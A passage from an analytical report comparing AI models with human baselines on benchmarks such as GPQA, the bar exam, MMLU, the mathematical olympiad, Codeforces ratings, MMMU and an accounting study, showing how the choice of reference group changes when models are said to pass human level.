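Later publications often quote a single expert score without its source. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, reports that PhD experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34% on the 198 Diamond questions. Both scores come from the full GPQA collection. The original non-experts could not have scored 34% on Diamond, because the filter used to select its questions limits their score to 33% or less.

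OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%". But that baseline comes from PhD holders whose results OpenAI announced ten months later. Inspect Evals credits the unrounded figure, 69.7%, to GPQA's original paper, and also gives an expert score of 65% on the same page. Stanford HAI still used 81.2% as the expert baseline in its 2026 edition. In March 2024, Anthropic more cautiously gave a range of 60% to 80% for experts.

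o1-preview scored 8 points above the experts on GPQA, nearly 4 points above them or 8 points below them, depending on the expert baseline.

Models have since far exceeded all these baselines. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an archived leaderboard, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a February 2026 model, at 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA because scores are so close to the maximum. By October, the top score at Artificial Analysis was 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, 15 points above the highest human figure. The two organizations' tests may differ slightly, but their results suggest that the top score rose less than a point in about seven months. In late 2024, it rose the 16 points from the lowest expert baseline to the highest in less than half that time.

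## What does an exam percentile compare a model with?

An exam percentile is the percentage of people in a stated group who scored below a given result. A model at the 90th percentile scored higher than 90% of that group, but the same score can fall at a very different percentile in another group. The best-documented example is GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which most American states require people to pass before they can practice law.

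OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and said it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. In *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the score for the sake of argument and compared it with the scores of several groups. GPT-4 ranked near the 90th percentile in one group and below the median in another.

### How GPT-4 got its score

Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours and is scored out of 400. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a supplied file. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, and 270 is enough in most of them.

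In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. Students averaged 68%. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, marked the written answers and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6. That is 70% of the marks, so they credited GPT-4 with 70% of the points, or 140 out of 200, for a total of 297. OpenAI reported 298, with one more point for multiple choice.

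The written half is much less certain. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed rubric and practice on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. The two researchers instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers that the state of Maryland had published without scores. They also knew at first that they were marking a model, although other lawyers who checked samples blind gave equal or higher marks. In the real exam, states rescale the written marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well everyone else wrote.

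### Four groups of exam takers

The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for the total score, and OpenAI did not explain how it got its figure. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers used results from Illinois in February 2019. Illinois had its own, similar exam at the time and published percentile charts for it.

States hold the exam in February and July, and the February takers are mostly people who have failed before. In Illinois in February 2021, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the 2019 chart, the median score is about 264 in February, which is too low to pass in most states, and about 282 in July.

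Even in July, about 23% of takers nationally are repeaters. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers only, and then among first-timers who passed. Nobody publishes their scores in enough detail, so the estimate takes several steps:

1. First-timers average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half. Since states scale the written half to match, Martínez doubles this to get an average total of 287.6.
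2. The scores are assumed to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
3. The pass mark and the share of people who fail give the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. The formula is σ = (pass mark − average) / *z*, where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of people below it. Martínez used New York's results and did not print the answer, but the published percentiles imply about 35 points.
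4. GPT-4's 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations above the average, and 62% of first-timers score lower.
5. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, Martínez removes everyone below 270, who make up about 31% of first-timers. The share of the remaining people below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%.

The same method gives percentiles for each half of the exam:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
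|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of Martínez's paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, while the results section puts it at the 45th. A table in the paper lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the abstract's figure may come from rounding GPT-4's score up. Both are below the median.

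However, whether GPT-4 beat the typical successful candidate depends on which state's pass mark we use. With New York's 266 instead of 270, GPT-4 moves up to the 48th percentile of people who passed. With 260, the pass mark in Alabama and Minnesota, it reaches the 51st.

The 15th percentile for written answers is probably a little too low, because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, including some people whose multiple-choice scores would have been good enough for them to pass the exam. The marking is a more serious problem. If the researchers' marks were 9 points too generous, GPT-4 would fall to the 31st percentile of July takers on the written half and below the 5th percentile of people who passed. GPT-4 did not score highly on other writing exams either. OpenAI put it at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and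 between the 8th and 22nd on a high school exam in English literature.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. But a weaker generation of students would probably change the percentile little. The July average on the multiple-choice half has risen since 2022 and reached 142.4 in 2025, according to the ABA Journal, the highest since 2013 apart from 2020. A one-point change in that average changes the average total score by about two points and GPT-4's percentile among July takers by about two. The February and July medians are 18 points apart, and neither argument justifies using the February group.

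Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez concedes that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed.

### Which average had GPT-4 passed?

Each group has its own median, and its own score for entering the top 10%. The following figures come from the Illinois charts for the first two groups and from Martínez's method for the others:

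| Reference group | Median score | Score for the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | 264 | 300 |
| July takers | 282 | 320 |
| First-time takers | 288 | about 332 |
| First-time takers who passed | about 301 | 340 |

The version of ChatGPT that Katz and colleagues tested scored 213. GPT-4 raised the record by 84 points to 297, so every baseline between those two scores has the same crossing date, March 14, 2023. These baselines include the pass mark and the first three medians. The typical first-timer scores 24 points higher than the typical February taker, but using either as the "average" test taker gives the same date.

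The median score of people who passed is about 3 points above GPT-4's, and a better prompt might have closed the gap. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with several prompts. When the prompt only asked GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, or about 150 points. When the prompt included sample questions and explanations, it got 79.5% right, or about 164 points. Adding 140 points for the written half gives 304, just above the median, so GPT-4 could have passed this baseline on its first day too.

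Otherwise the crossing probably came within about a year. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which is worth about 173 points if we extend Martínez's conversion. The model would then have needed about 128 points on the written half to pass the median, 12 fewer than GPT-4 got. This is an estimate because Anthropic didn't report a score for that half.

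The choice of group matters more for a claim about the top 10%, because the required score ranges from 300 to 340 depending on the group. If Claude 3 Opus wrote no better than GPT-4, its total would have been about 313, and the record would have risen by 15 points in a year. At that rate, the 40-point difference would move the crossing date by more than two and a half years. Written answers were presumably improving too, so the real delay was probably shorter.

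Even the highest of these baselines describes people who had just prepared for the exam (mostly recent graduates) rather than practicing lawyers. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, since a pass is all they need for a license. Martínez points out that a high percentile therefore means less here than on a law school admission test, where a better score can get someone into a better school.

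### Legal essays after GPT-4

GPT-4's written answers were below the July median, so the crossing date for legal writing is later than the date for the whole exam. Law school finals give some idea of how much later. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that University of Maryland professors gave their spring 2025 finals to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. A curved grade is a kind of percentile because it depends on rank in the class. o3's grades included three A+s and an A. Three semesters earlier, the professors had found that GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D.

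Results from other countries have been less impressive. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports an average of 25.6 out of 100 for o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on the writing task. The highest average for a single model was 37.1, which Claude 3 Opus reached when the researchers supplied the relevant laws. o3, which had earned top grades in Maryland, averaged about 30. The marking schemes differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a crossing date for American law students can't be used as one for Japan.

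*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares models directly with people on essays from the Thai bar exam. The researchers mixed answers from eight models with those of 42 students and didn't tell the graders which were which. The students averaged 12 out of 30, and the best of them scored 21. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, but five of the eight models scored at or below the student median of 11.5.

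The usual pass mark on the Thai essays is 15, so the average student would fail. A steadily improving model would therefore overtake the average student before it passed the exam. On the American July exam, the median of 282 is above the usual pass mark of 270, so the model would pass the exam before it overtook the median test-taker.

### MMLU's two human baselines

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, in 2020. They reported an average score of 34.5% for crowd workers and estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

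The 89.8% figure is an estimate, and no person or group ever scored it. Many of the questions came from real exams, and where possible Hendrycks and colleagues looked up the accuracy of someone at the 95th percentile of the people who took the exam. Where they couldn't find this, they made an educated guess. They then combined the figures into one score, which represents a team of specialists, as on GPQA, rather than a single expert.

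The reference groups also differ from subject to subject. Even on the same test, such as the bar exam, the 95th percentile can be a much higher standard in one group of test takers than in another. An average of percentiles across subjects doesn't correspond to the 95th percentile of any single population.

GPT-3's 44% on MMLU was already above the crowd workers' average when the benchmark came out. The date when a model first passed the expert baseline is disputed. In December 2023 Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the benchmark.

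Google got that score with a variant of majority voting. It took 32 answers from the model for each question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave without writing out its reasoning. The more usual method puts five worked examples in the prompt and asks for one answer. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that method, according to Anthropic's comparison table. That is 6 points below the expert baseline, and also below GPT-4's 86.4%.

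Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% with the usual method in March 2024, or 88.2% when it wrote out its reasoning. In June, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* listed 88.7% for GPT-4o, which also wrote out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 models exceeded 90% in September with a single answer per question. The crossing therefore came in December 2023 if Google's 32 attempts are allowed, or in 2024, by September at the latest, if only one is. That is between about three and a half and four and a quarter years after GPT-3.

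A slightly different estimate of expert ability would have changed the date even more. When models were given five examples and allowed one answer per question, the best score rose by only 0.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a year later. By that method, a model passed a baseline of 86% in March 2023, but none had passed 87% a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate relies partly on guesswork, and the answer key contains errors, so Gemini Ultra's lead of 0.2 points over the "experts" means very little.

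### Medals at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high school students, whom each country selects through its own competitions. Contestants write proofs for six problems worth 7 points each, so the maximum is 42. The organizers set the medal thresholds after marking, aiming to give medals to about half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3. Gold therefore goes to roughly the top twelfth and silver or better to the top quarter.

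The medal thresholds are at about the 92nd percentile for gold, the 75th for silver and the 50th for bronze, but only among the contestants, who are some of the best young mathematicians in the world. Most high school students couldn't solve even one of the easier problems, so a contestant who wins no medal is still far above the average student. A model could do better than nearly everyone of high school age and still rank at the bottom of the olympiad.

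AI first reached the silver threshold in July 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours for the whole exam. If models must keep to the contestants' time limit, the date for silver would be later.

A year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. The threshold had risen by 6 points since 2024, because medals depend on how well the other contestants do. Unlike a rating in programming contests, a medal alone can't be used to compare one year's field with the next.

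Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these gold medals were weak evidence of new abilities. The olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was among the three hardest since 2000, and no AI system solved it. On a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the American team, the five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 but won only silver.

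A system that solves every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 28 in a usual year, which was worth silver in 2024. In 2025 the same system would have scored 35 and won gold without any improvement. Epoch AI does see progress in reliability, because the models had only one chance to submit each proof and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

In July 2026 an AI model received full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems. According to Al Bilad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026), a model from Huawei also scored the maximum of 42. No contestant can score higher, so AI had at least equaled the best contestant as well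 as the gold medalists.

AFP's *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) announced in its headline that AI had caught up with humans. If the baseline is a contestant at the silver or gold medal threshold, AI had caught up one or two years earlier.

Silver, gold and full marks came exactly a year apart partly because the olympiad is held only once a year. A model that becomes good enough for gold in August can't show it on new olympiad problems until the following July. Other tests suggest that models had the necessary skills somewhat earlier. In May 2025, two months before the gold medals, Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem from the American national olympiad rated 30 for difficulty, harder than any of the five the models solved in July.

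## When does a competition rating count as human level or expert level?

Olympiad medals depend on who else takes part that year, but a competition rating should mean the same thing from one contest to the next. AI companies most often quote ratings from Codeforces, a website where people race to write programs that solve algorithmic puzzles. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of active users at about 170,000, so a rating seems to place a model precisely among a large human population. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a rating of 808, and its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 2724 for o3, which would place it among the top 200 active users.

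### How a model gets a rating

Codeforces adapted its ratings from the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts who will finish higher:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, and an 800-point lead gives it odds of 100 to 1.

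A person's rating builds up over many contests. A model has no such history, so researchers work backward from a result. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, give a model the problems from a past contest, score its programs by the contest's rules and see where it would have ranked among the people who took part. If it would have come *m*th, they solve this equation for its rating, *r*:

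*m* = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *rᵢ*) / 400))

Here *rᵢ* is the rating of contestant *i*, and the sum runs over all contestants. Each term is the chance that contestant *i* beats the model. A higher *r* makes every term smaller, so only one value of *r* satisfies the equation.

Suppose four people with ratings of 2000, 1600, 1600 and 1200 enter a contest, and a model comes second. If its rating were 1600, the four people would have chances of 91%, 50%, 50% and 9% of beating it. These add up to 2, so 1600 is the answer. If the model had come first, the chances would have to add up to 1, which happens at a rating of about 1886. That is still lower than the rating of the best person it beat. (Strictly speaking, the sum is the number of people who should finish ahead of the model, which is one less than its rank. In a contest with thousands of entrants this hardly matters, except near the very top.)

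A rating from a single contest is weak evidence of a model's skill. In Quan and colleagues' tests, most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, because solving one more problem can raise a weak model's rating a lot. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. OpenAI used 12 contests to rate o3.

Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, chosen so that a person with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. LiveCodeBench Pro (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues) uses these difficulty ratings, rather than rankings, to find the rating that best explains which problems a model solved and which it failed. This method doesn't count speed, although people in a real contest get more points for finishing sooner.

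### From a rating to a percentile

Like an exam score, a rating becomes a percentile only when somebody chooses a population. OpenAI put o1's rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile of human competitors. Quan and colleagues collected the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, and in their table 1673 falls between the 92nd and 93rd percentiles. The two sources disagree much more about weak models:

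| Model and rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile in Quan and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview, 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1, 1673 | 89th | 92nd to 93rd |
| o1-ioi, 2214 | 98th | above the 99th |

o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for programming contests. The percentiles in LiveCodeBench Pro are close to those of Quan and colleagues. In both, for example, a rating of about 1440 is at the 82nd percentile.

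The gap is probably because OpenAI used Codeforces' leaderboard of active participants, while the other table seems to include everyone with a rating. About 15% of the users in that table have ratings between 348 and 478. Quan and colleagues describe ratings as starting at zero and moving halfway toward a person's performance after each contest, so many of these users have probably entered only one or two. Without this 15%, GPT-4o would drop from the 31st percentile to the 19th, and the median rating would rise from 1073 to about 1184. o1 would drop by only about one percentile.

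Whether a model ranks in the top 10% can depend on the comparison group. o1 beat more than 90% of all users but only 89% of OpenAI's reference group.

Neither population resembles the general public. Many people use Codeforces casually, for instance to practice for job interviews, but even they can program and have chosen to do it in timed contests. A model that matches the median user is therefore much better at programming than the average adult.

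Codeforces also gives users titles, including "Expert" at a rating of 1600 and "Grandmaster" at 2400. "Expert level" is a fairly modest standard among people who compete, since about one user in ten has a rating of 1600 or more, and an "Expert" may be a student who has never had a programming job. "Grandmaster level" is a very high standard. The 99th percentile is 2157, so fewer than one user in a hundred reaches 2400.

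### When models crossed each level

GPT-4o's rating was well below the median of 1073 by every method. OpenAI rated it 808, while Quan and colleagues rated a later version 668 and LiveCodeBench Pro rated that same version 592, so the disagreement doesn't affect any crossing date.

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had already passed the median in December 2023. It could write up to a million programs for a problem before choosing 10 to submit. OpenAI's paper puts it at the 85th percentile, which corresponds to a rating of 1,478 in Quan and colleagues' table, below "Expert". Its results in individual contests imply a rating of about 1,630 to 1,650, slightly above the "Expert" threshold. If AlphaCode 2 doesn't count as an "Expert", the first models to reach that level were o1 and the smaller o1-mini, nine months later.

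| Human baseline | Rating | First announced result above it | First released model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user | 1073 | By December 2023 (AlphaCode 2) | September 2024 (o1-preview) |
| "Expert" | 1600 | December 2023 (AlphaCode 2) or September 2024 (o1 and o1-mini) | September 2024 (o1-mini) |
| "Grandmaster" | 2400 | December 2024 (o3) | April 2025 (o4-mini) |
| Top 200 active users | 2724 or lower | December 2024 (o3) | Probably April 2025 (o4-mini) |
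| Highest-rated user | 4009 | Not by February 2026 | Not by February 2026 |

The table uses the ratings that companies reported, but independent tests can give later dates, even for the easy levels. OpenAI reported a rating of 1650 for o1-mini, but Quan and colleagues measured 1578, which is 22 points short of "Expert". If the lower figure is right, no released model reached "Expert" until the full o1 came out in December.

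From o1 to o3, the ratings of OpenAI's models rose by 1,051 points in 99 days, or about 320 a month. At that pace, models would gain the 800 points between "Expert" and "Grandmaster" in about two and a half months. Two people who disagree about which of these titles counts as expert level could therefore give dates less than three months apart.

o3's rating describes a system with a lot of computing power rather than one answer from a chatbot. For each problem it wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function chose up to 10 to submit. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 programs were right, but the scoring function picked one of them first.

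### The last step to the best human

The strongest programmers can have nearly the same percentile but very different ratings. In Quan and colleagues' table, the 99th percentile is 1,809 rating points above the 1st, and the highest-rated user is another 1,852 points above the 99th. A model at the 99th percentile is therefore only about halfway between the 1st percentile's rating and the highest user's.

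*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* is inconsistent about how close o3 came to the best humans. Its conclusion claims that with more computing power, models "nearly match the best humans in the world", but an appendix says that the very best humans "remain much stronger than o3". The results support the appendix. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, or about 72%, while the best people solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. By the Elo formula, a competitor rated 2724 would finish ahead of one rated 4009 about once in 1,600 contests.

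In February 2026 Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A contestant rated 4009 would still be favored over the model by about 24 to 1. The top reported AI rating had risen 731 points in the 14 months since o3, or roughly 50 a month, about a sixth of the pace in late 2024. This rate is only approximate because the two companies may have tested differently. Models released since February 2026 may well have closed the gap to 4009.

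The gap between "Grandmaster" and the highest-rated user is 1,609 points. A model improving at the pace of late 2024 would gain that many points in five months, but at the slower pace it would take more than two and a half years.

### Live contests

All the ratings above come from contests that had already ended. A live contest is a cleaner test because nobody has published solutions yet, and the model has to follow the same rules as everyone else.

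OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. Like the human contestants, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. On Codeforces, it was at the 98th percentile. Each country sends only its top four students to the olympiad, so the median contestant is much stronger than the median Codeforces user.

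The limit on submissions mattered even more. o1-ioi scored 362 points when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Its successor, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions. Whether o1-ioi or o3 was the first to reach gold on the 2024 problems therefore depends on the submission limit.

AI results in programming contests improved quickly in 2025. In July, OpenAI's model came a close second to a human programmer at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a ten-hour contest. In August, an OpenAI system scored high enough at the International Olympiad in Informatics to rank sixth among 330 contestants. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11.

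If that winning team is the baseline, AI can therefore be said to have passed the best humans in September 2025. By ratings, it was still more than 500 points behind them five months later. Both claims can be true because the teams consist of three university students who share a computer, and the world's highest-rated programmers may be too old to enter. A single contest is also weaker evidence of skill than a rating, since even a competitor facing odds of 24 to 1 wins occasionally.

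### Which contests the model enters

Codeforces sorts its contests by difficulty. Division 4 is for people rated up to 1400, and Division 1 is for people rated 1900 or higher. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models on two contests from each division. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4. Kimi K2 was rated about 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4.

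Part of the reason is that easy contests limit how high a rating can go. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated 51 contests with two small NVIDIA models. First place earned a rating of only about 1,500 in Division 4, 1,700 in Division 3 and 2,200 in Division 2. In one Division 3 contest, the larger model came 22nd and the smaller one 852nd out of more than 24,000, but both got a rating of 1,715. A model tested only on these contests could not be rated "Grandmaster", however good it was.

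The formula also has something like a floor. Both models failed every problem in one Division 1 contest and tied for last place, yet the formula gave them a rating of 938, which would put them above 40% of all Codeforces users. The rating was this high because it depends partly on the strength of the other contestants, who were very strong.

OpenAI reasonably tested o3 on Division 1 contests, because those contests can distinguish a "Grandmaster" from an "Expert". Quan and colleagues left Division 1 out because most models in their study couldn't solve even its easiest problems. Each choice suits the models tested, but the difference makes the two sets of ratings harder to compare.

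### How the tester calculates the rating

Contest rules deduct points for wrong submissions made before the right one, so the order of a model's attempts matters. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared the best order, in which a correct program comes first, with the worst, in which all the failures come first. The largest difference was 394 points, for one model in one contest. The average difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it grew from 17 points with three attempts per problem to 70 with nine.

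Chance also affects ratings. Across three runs of the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, while Kimi K2's average varied by no more than 30 points. DeepSeek v3.1's rating in a single contest differed by 1,348 points depending on whether it solved one hard problem.

Whether DeepSeek's R1 model counts as an "Expert" depends on which rating is used. Zheng, Dong and colleagues note that its developer first reported a rating of 2029, but a later report gave the same version 1530. LiveCodeBench Pro rates R1 at 1442. The first rating is well above the "Expert" threshold, and the other two are below it.

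Testers also disagree about how to treat speed. Quan and colleagues assume a model submits its programs within the first minute, which earns it extra points. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. That criticism applies less to o3, because for each problem it solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of people who solved the problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI says o3's real speed would have earned it a higher rating.

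The biggest dispute about a leading model's rating concerns o4-mini, which OpenAI reported at 2719 with several attempts per problem and a terminal for testing its programs. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave the high-effort version one attempt and no terminal, and got 2116. At medium effort, they found that the rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap of about 400 points from OpenAI's figure. Human contestants can run their programs before submitting them, so giving the model a terminal arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

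### From rating points to months

Dividing each difference by the pace of progress turns it into a change in the crossing date. The table uses the two rough paces from above, 320 points a month for late 2024 and 50 a month for the following year:

| Source of the difference | Points | Change in date at the fast pace | Change in date at the slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions, average for DeepSeek v3.1 with nine attempts | 70 | 1 week | 6 weeks |
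| Assumption about typing speed | 200–300 | 3–4 weeks | 4–6 months |
| Repeat runs, largest difference | 349 | 5 weeks | 7 months |
| Order of submissions, largest difference | 394 | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| Two reports on DeepSeek-R1 | 499 | 7 weeks | 10 months |
| Two tests of o4-mini | 603 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Choice of division, largest difference | 1,122 | 3½ months | 22 months |

Several rows are worst cases, and a tester who averages over many contests and runs will usually do better, but the o4-mini row is realistic. By OpenAI's ratings, AI reached "Grandmaster" in December 2024 with o3. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was rated 2439 in November 2025, while the best model in the original study had reached only 2116. Changing the test moved the date by about 11 months, close to the 12 months in the table.

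The same model can get a lower rating on a different set of contests. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 on more recent contests. This took it from within 100 points of "Grandmaster" to about 500 points below. They suspect that organizers have started to pick problems that models are bad at, to keep contestants from cheating with AI.

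## Does "expert" mean the typical professional, the best one or a team?

Two people who both compare AI with experts can still give different dates for when it passed them, because experts' scores vary. MMMU, the test of college-level questions with diagrams and charts, has three published expert scores for the same 900 questions: 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%.

### MMMU's three levels

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2024) used college seniors as the human experts in *MMMU*. They recruited 90, three for each of the test's 30 subjects, and gave each student 30 questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. Yue and colleagues built the test to track progress toward "Expert AGI", which an earlier proposal set at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but they concede that no MMMU score corresponds directly to that percentile.

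Each student answered only a thirtieth of the questions, so none of the three scores comes from one person. The "best" score presumably combines the top student's results in each subject, so it would represent 30 specialists chosen after the answers were marked.

Choosing the top scorer in each subject after the test selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose the three students in every subject were equally able, with an 82.5% chance of getting any question right. Their scores on 30 questions would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaged across subjects, the highest of the three scores would be about 88% and the lowest about 77%, which is almost what Yue and colleagues reported. Chance explains less of the gap if some questions are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Even so, 88.6% probably overstates how well the same top students would do on new questions.

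A model first passed the lowest level on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced a score of 78.2% for o1, up from 69.1% for GPT-4o. OpenAI called o1 the first model "to be competitive with human experts" on MMMU. It was competitive with the weakest students but still more than 4 points below the middle level. The site LLM Reference lists 82.9% for o3 at its release on April 16, 2025, apparently the first score above the middle level. o3 passed that level by 0.3 points, or about three questions out of 900.

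The top level is harder to date because testers moved on to MMMU-Pro, a revised version that is meant to be harder. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, an archived leaderboard, compares its scores with the students' 88.6% and concludes that models have slightly surpassed the best experts, but the students never took that version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on it in February 2026. Claude Fable 5, which was out by mid-June, scored 89.3%. (Stanford HAI gives the same scores as Vals AI for Google's two leading models but labels them MMMU, so its figures probably come from the revised version too.)

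Models tested on both versions scored slightly lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, by 0.8 points for o1 and 2.5 points for o3. A model that scores above 88.6% on MMMU-Pro would therefore probably also score above 88.6% on MMMU, and models had probably passed the top expert level by June 2026 at the latest.

| MMMU level | Score | First model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 76.2% | September 2024 (o1) |
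| Middle | 82.6% | April 2025 (o3) |
| Highest | 88.6% | Probably by June 2026 (Claude Fable 5 or an earlier model) |

The levels are almost equally spaced, but models took 7 months to get from the lowest to the middle and may have taken up to 14 more to reach the highest. Someone who uses "expert" to mean the best students could therefore give a date up to 21 months later than someone who means the weakest.

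### Twelve accountants

The gap between typical and outstanding professionals can be far wider than on MMMU. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes a study by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers. Mercor gave 12 accountants four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to find the right numbers in working files, do the calculations and fill in a table. The accountants averaged about 37%, and their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%.

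Barton calls the 12 accountants "junior", although all were licensed and they averaged five and a half years' experience. The people who wrote the exercises had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The 55% figure is only a guess, but it gives a third possible baseline, between the average and the best.

According to Barton, OpenAI's o3 passed the 37% average in spring 2025. GPT-5 reached about 69% that August, above the score expected of a mid-level accountant. Claude Opus 5, which was out by September 1, 2026, scored 100% on all 20 attempts. The top AI score therefore passed the best human result within 13 months of GPT-5. If scores had kept rising at the rate seen between o3 and GPT-5, the top score would have reached 90% before the end of 2025, though progress may have slowed near the top.

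Models took somewhere between 4 and 17 months to go from the average accountant's score to the best result, even though the two baselines are 53 points apart. GPT-5 scored 14 points above the "mid-level" guess of 55%, so that guess could be nearly 14 points too low and models would still have passed the mid-level baseline by August 2025.

The best result, 90%, seems to be the highest score on a single exercise, and the accountant who got it may have done worse on the other three. If so, models passed the best accountant's average before they passed 90%.

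The 37% figure is also a poor measure of the ability of accountants in general. It comes from only twelve people and four exercises that cover a small part of the job. The exercises were simplified versions of tasks that Mercor had designed to defeat AI models, with hidden details that affected one another, so overlooking one number could ruin most of an answer. The accountants also lacked the colleagues and knowledge of the company that they would have at work. Barton acknowledges these limits and says the exercises tested what AI is best at.

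Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells benchmarks and expert-made data. A finding that ordinary professional tasks are now too easy for models supports the case for buying harder ones. Still, the choice of accountants can't easily explain the steep rise from near 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Opus 5, because that rise compares only the models' scores.

### One team of mathematicians or eight

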